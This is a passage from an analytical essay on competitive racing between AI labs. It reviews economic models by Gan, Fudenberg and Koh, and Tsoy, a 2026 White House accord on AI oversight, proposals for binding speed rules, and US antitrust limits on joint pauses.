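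In Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger. The smaller share follows from his assumption that adding labs doesn't increase the danger at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as labs join, but total danger still rises in the cases he calculated, from one lab to five.

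### How far the assumptions decide the result

Gan's model takes two inputs, the 18 months for racing labs and the 75% probability of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and he chose the *κ* that would make them do so. He did not measure *κ* from customers who switched, researchers who left or investors who sold. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it also depends on the scenario.

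This way of choosing *κ* attributes to the commercial prize any speed that the other terms don't account for. Discounting and the labs' neglect of danger to one another account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%, so the contest has to account for the rest. But a lab may also hurry because its leaders want to beat China, cure diseases or make scientific history, and Gan's method would count those motives as a larger *κ*. His model therefore can't establish that fear of losing business makes labs race.

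The six-month figure is uncertain for the same reason. The assumed racing speed determines only the product of *κ* and π, the prize's share of the industry's value. If the prize were a quarter of that value instead of half, *κ* would have to be 0.15, and a lab six months behind would have a 17% chance of winning instead of 24%. If the prize were three-quarters of the value, the lab's chance would be 27%. All three combinations fit Gan's racing speed equally well.

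The payoff also omits revenue from customers during the race. Labs in the model lose nothing by moving chips from customers to research, whereas a real lab would lose sales and might be unable to pay its suppliers. Adding revenue could therefore make the labs race more slowly, but it could also make them race faster, since new AI models bring in so much of Anthropic's income. The model also omits the possibility that researchers resign.

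Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any policy. Under his common rule, labs would do hardly any capability research for nearly six years, yet someone would still have to pay for thousands of times as many chips. Investors finance data centres partly because they expect better AI, so a long slowdown would probably slow the growth in computing power. The race under the common rule would then last longer than 69 months.

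The results depend a good deal on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 at the higher level of danger. Gan also calculates how much of the gap between racing and the common rule is due to the contest. At the higher level of danger, the share is 91% if he removes the contest first and 39% if he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates. Averaged over both orders, the share is 65% at the higher level and 44% at the lower one.

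If the risk is below about 12%, Gan's model doesn't need the contest between labs to explain the race. Labs that care only about discounting, and ignore the danger they pose to one another, would already race faster than he assumes. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though he argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. Someone who accepts the surveys' figures could not use his model to blame commercial rivalry for the race.

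He also assumes that extra time makes AI safer, because safety research keeps producing knowledge that protects later systems. Without that knowledge, slowing down would only expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

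In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader may pause until either safety or its rival catches up. If it pauses, the two firms eventually draw level and advance together only as fast as safety does. But if safety is far behind, the leader would have to wait too long, so it races on to keep its lead.

Whether the firms pace themselves depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from going faster. Besides the hazard, three quantities matter: the rate *α* at which a firm's profit grows as it develops its own AI, the rate *β* at which its profit shrinks as its rival develops AI, and the fraction *g* of the firms' top speed at which safety advances.

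| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but no longer an unconditional race |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm does better when both race than when both pace. The upper limit is *α*, the full rate of growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival will race regardless. In that case, slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than *α*.

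With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace together, but a race can also continue indefinitely. In a case Fudenberg and Koh work through, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up, but the rival never reciprocates. The leader earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing immediately, which is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm in the race.

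This result differs from Gan's partly because each firm knows that if it breaks away from the agreed pace, its rival may retaliate by racing. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also earn profits throughout, so a disaster costs them income they already have. In Gan's model, the main attraction is a prize that only one lab can win.

A firm's need for quick returns can also make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that greater patience never favours racing, and that it favours pacing if the hazard grows as AI moves further beyond what is safe. A lab that must raise money within months presumably gives less weight to distant profits than one with years of cash, so it has more reason to race.

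In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the trailing firm always races, but the risk depends only on the most advanced AI, so its racing adds no risk until it catches up. This result depends on the assumption that equally capable AI is equally safe, whichever firm builds it. If the trailing firm catches up by skipping tests, its AI could be the more dangerous of the two, a case the model doesn't cover.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose safety advances at half the speed at which a firm can work, and its rival keeps to that safe pace. If the firm works at full speed for six months before the rival notices, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate hazards, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step could help by revealing a lab's internal progress sooner, so the lab would gain less by racing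 in secret.

### When customers pay for safety

Unsafe models can also hurt the businesses that use them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. In its example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation. A safer model saves the agency money, so the agency will pay more for access. The provider can therefore profit from safety even if it suffers none of the damage.

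The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide whether to pay for more safety training of their own, then compete for customers. If the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but total safety doesn't fall.

The provider may still invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a $6 million safety project would save each of ten firms $1 million. If the provider can recover half of those savings through higher fees, it receives $5 million and loses $1 million, although the industry would gain $4 million overall. The firms would be better off paying the provider a little more, but when each negotiates separately, none has a reason to cover the others' share.

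Tsoy finds that an AI provider invests more in safety if it charges a flat fee on top of the cost of running the AI than if it adds a markup to each token, because the markup discourages use. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, which is closer to the per-token markup.

Tsoy's results lend some support to Zuckerberg's claim that a lab can benefit commercially from making agents that do what people ask. But Tsoy's model has only one provider, so no competitor can take the provider's customers while it tests. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers errors that more training data can reduce. A travel agency will pay to avoid a lawsuit over a booking, but has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

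These models are largely compatible. Customers can reward a lab for preventing the failures they notice, while competition for the lead gives the same lab a reason to neglect dangers that everyone shares.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of oversight that it asks each company to set up:

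- internal controls that monitor what the company's AI can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

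The agreement doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so a lab in Gan's model gains just as much from speeding up after signing as before, and the race continues at the same pace. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that, because each lab could still choose its speed.

The audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. Gan calculates that if every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond to the extra safety by racing faster. With a common rule on speed as well, the probability would be 4%. But the accord doesn't require companies to devote five times as much computing power to safety, so its effect could be much smaller.

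Audits could also slow the race indirectly, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves more easily when they can see each other's progress. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, and results kept inside one company don't reassure its rivals.

### A binding common rule

A rule on speed could take several forms. In a companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines proposals from the AI Futures Project, including these:

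- Labs must reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research, for example 70% and 25%. A regulator would have to check how they classify their computing work.
- Labs must stop improving their most capable AI for a time. A regulator would have to confirm that no computing power was training or improving models.
- Labs may use only older AI, for example nine months old, to help with their research. A regulator would have to know which model the researchers were using.
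- A lab may not create more than a set risk of catastrophe, for example 1% a month. Outside assessors would have to estimate that risk.

The last proposal targets the danger directly, but nobody can measure that danger reliably. The other proposals depend on things a regulator can observe more easily, though a lab might label capability research as safety work.

Any rule in one country also has to account for rivals abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign competitor would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's labs stopped. In Gan's racing model, the probability of catastrophe under the common rule is 47% if the delay is limited to 12 months, compared with 6% if there is no time limit.

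A regulator may not be able to keep both the risk and the delay within their limits. In the companion paper's scenario, safety research has to make the final AI system about 57 times safer to keep the risk under a ceiling close to 1% a month. That takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the whole race can last no more than 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't meet both limits.

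In Gan's racing model, labs would also slow down without a speed limit if they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable. None could then get ahead, so they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This works only if no lab keeps research private or publishes late. Publishing would also give foreign competitors the same findings, an effect Gan leaves out of his calculations.

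### Antitrust limits on an agreement

If governments don't impose a common rule, labs could try to agree on one themselves, but US antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without weighing their benefits. For most other agreements, they apply a "rule of reason" and compare the benefits with the harm to competition.

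An agreement to pause development could count as a restriction of output. Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which labs would pause when one lab's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities:

| Form of pause | How it would work | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, if there is no express or implied agreement |
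| Contract between labs | Labs promise one another to pause after a failed test | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs with the same auditor and pauses if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, but independent and objective tests would help the labs' case |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Gan's results suggest that separate pauses reduce the danger much less than a common rule, and that labs have reason to abandon such pauses. A contract could bind all the labs, but it carries the greatest legal risk. A legal requirement would bind them without that risk, at least within one country.

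The accord's regular meetings probably carry less legal risk than an agreement to pause, because they concern safety controls rather than speed. Gan points out that US law already allows courts to weigh the benefits of some joint standard-setting, and thinks rules on research speed and safety should be treated differently from agreements on prices or output. But he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Labs that meet to discuss how fast to release models could also learn things that help them keep prices high.

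OpenAI's promise to help a competitor might raise similar problems. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks that stopping alone might be lawful, but that arranging to help the rival could turn the decision into an agreement that restricts output. The charter is vague about when the promise would apply, so these problems may never arise.

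Officials' reluctance to bring antitrust cases gives labs only limited protection. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, said that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was talking about market concentration, not a joint pause. Even if federal officials tolerated a pause, state attorneys general and private companies could still sue.

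Baasch also called it a blessing that the United States had at least five frontier labs, which kept overtaking one another. This competition gives customers better models and makes switching easier, but in Gan's model it makes the race more dangerous. Reducing the number of labs from three to two would lower the probability of catastrophe to 53%, about as much as raising every lab's safety share to 25%. The model doesn't include the higher prices customers might then pay, or the risk of leaving two companies in control of such powerful technology.
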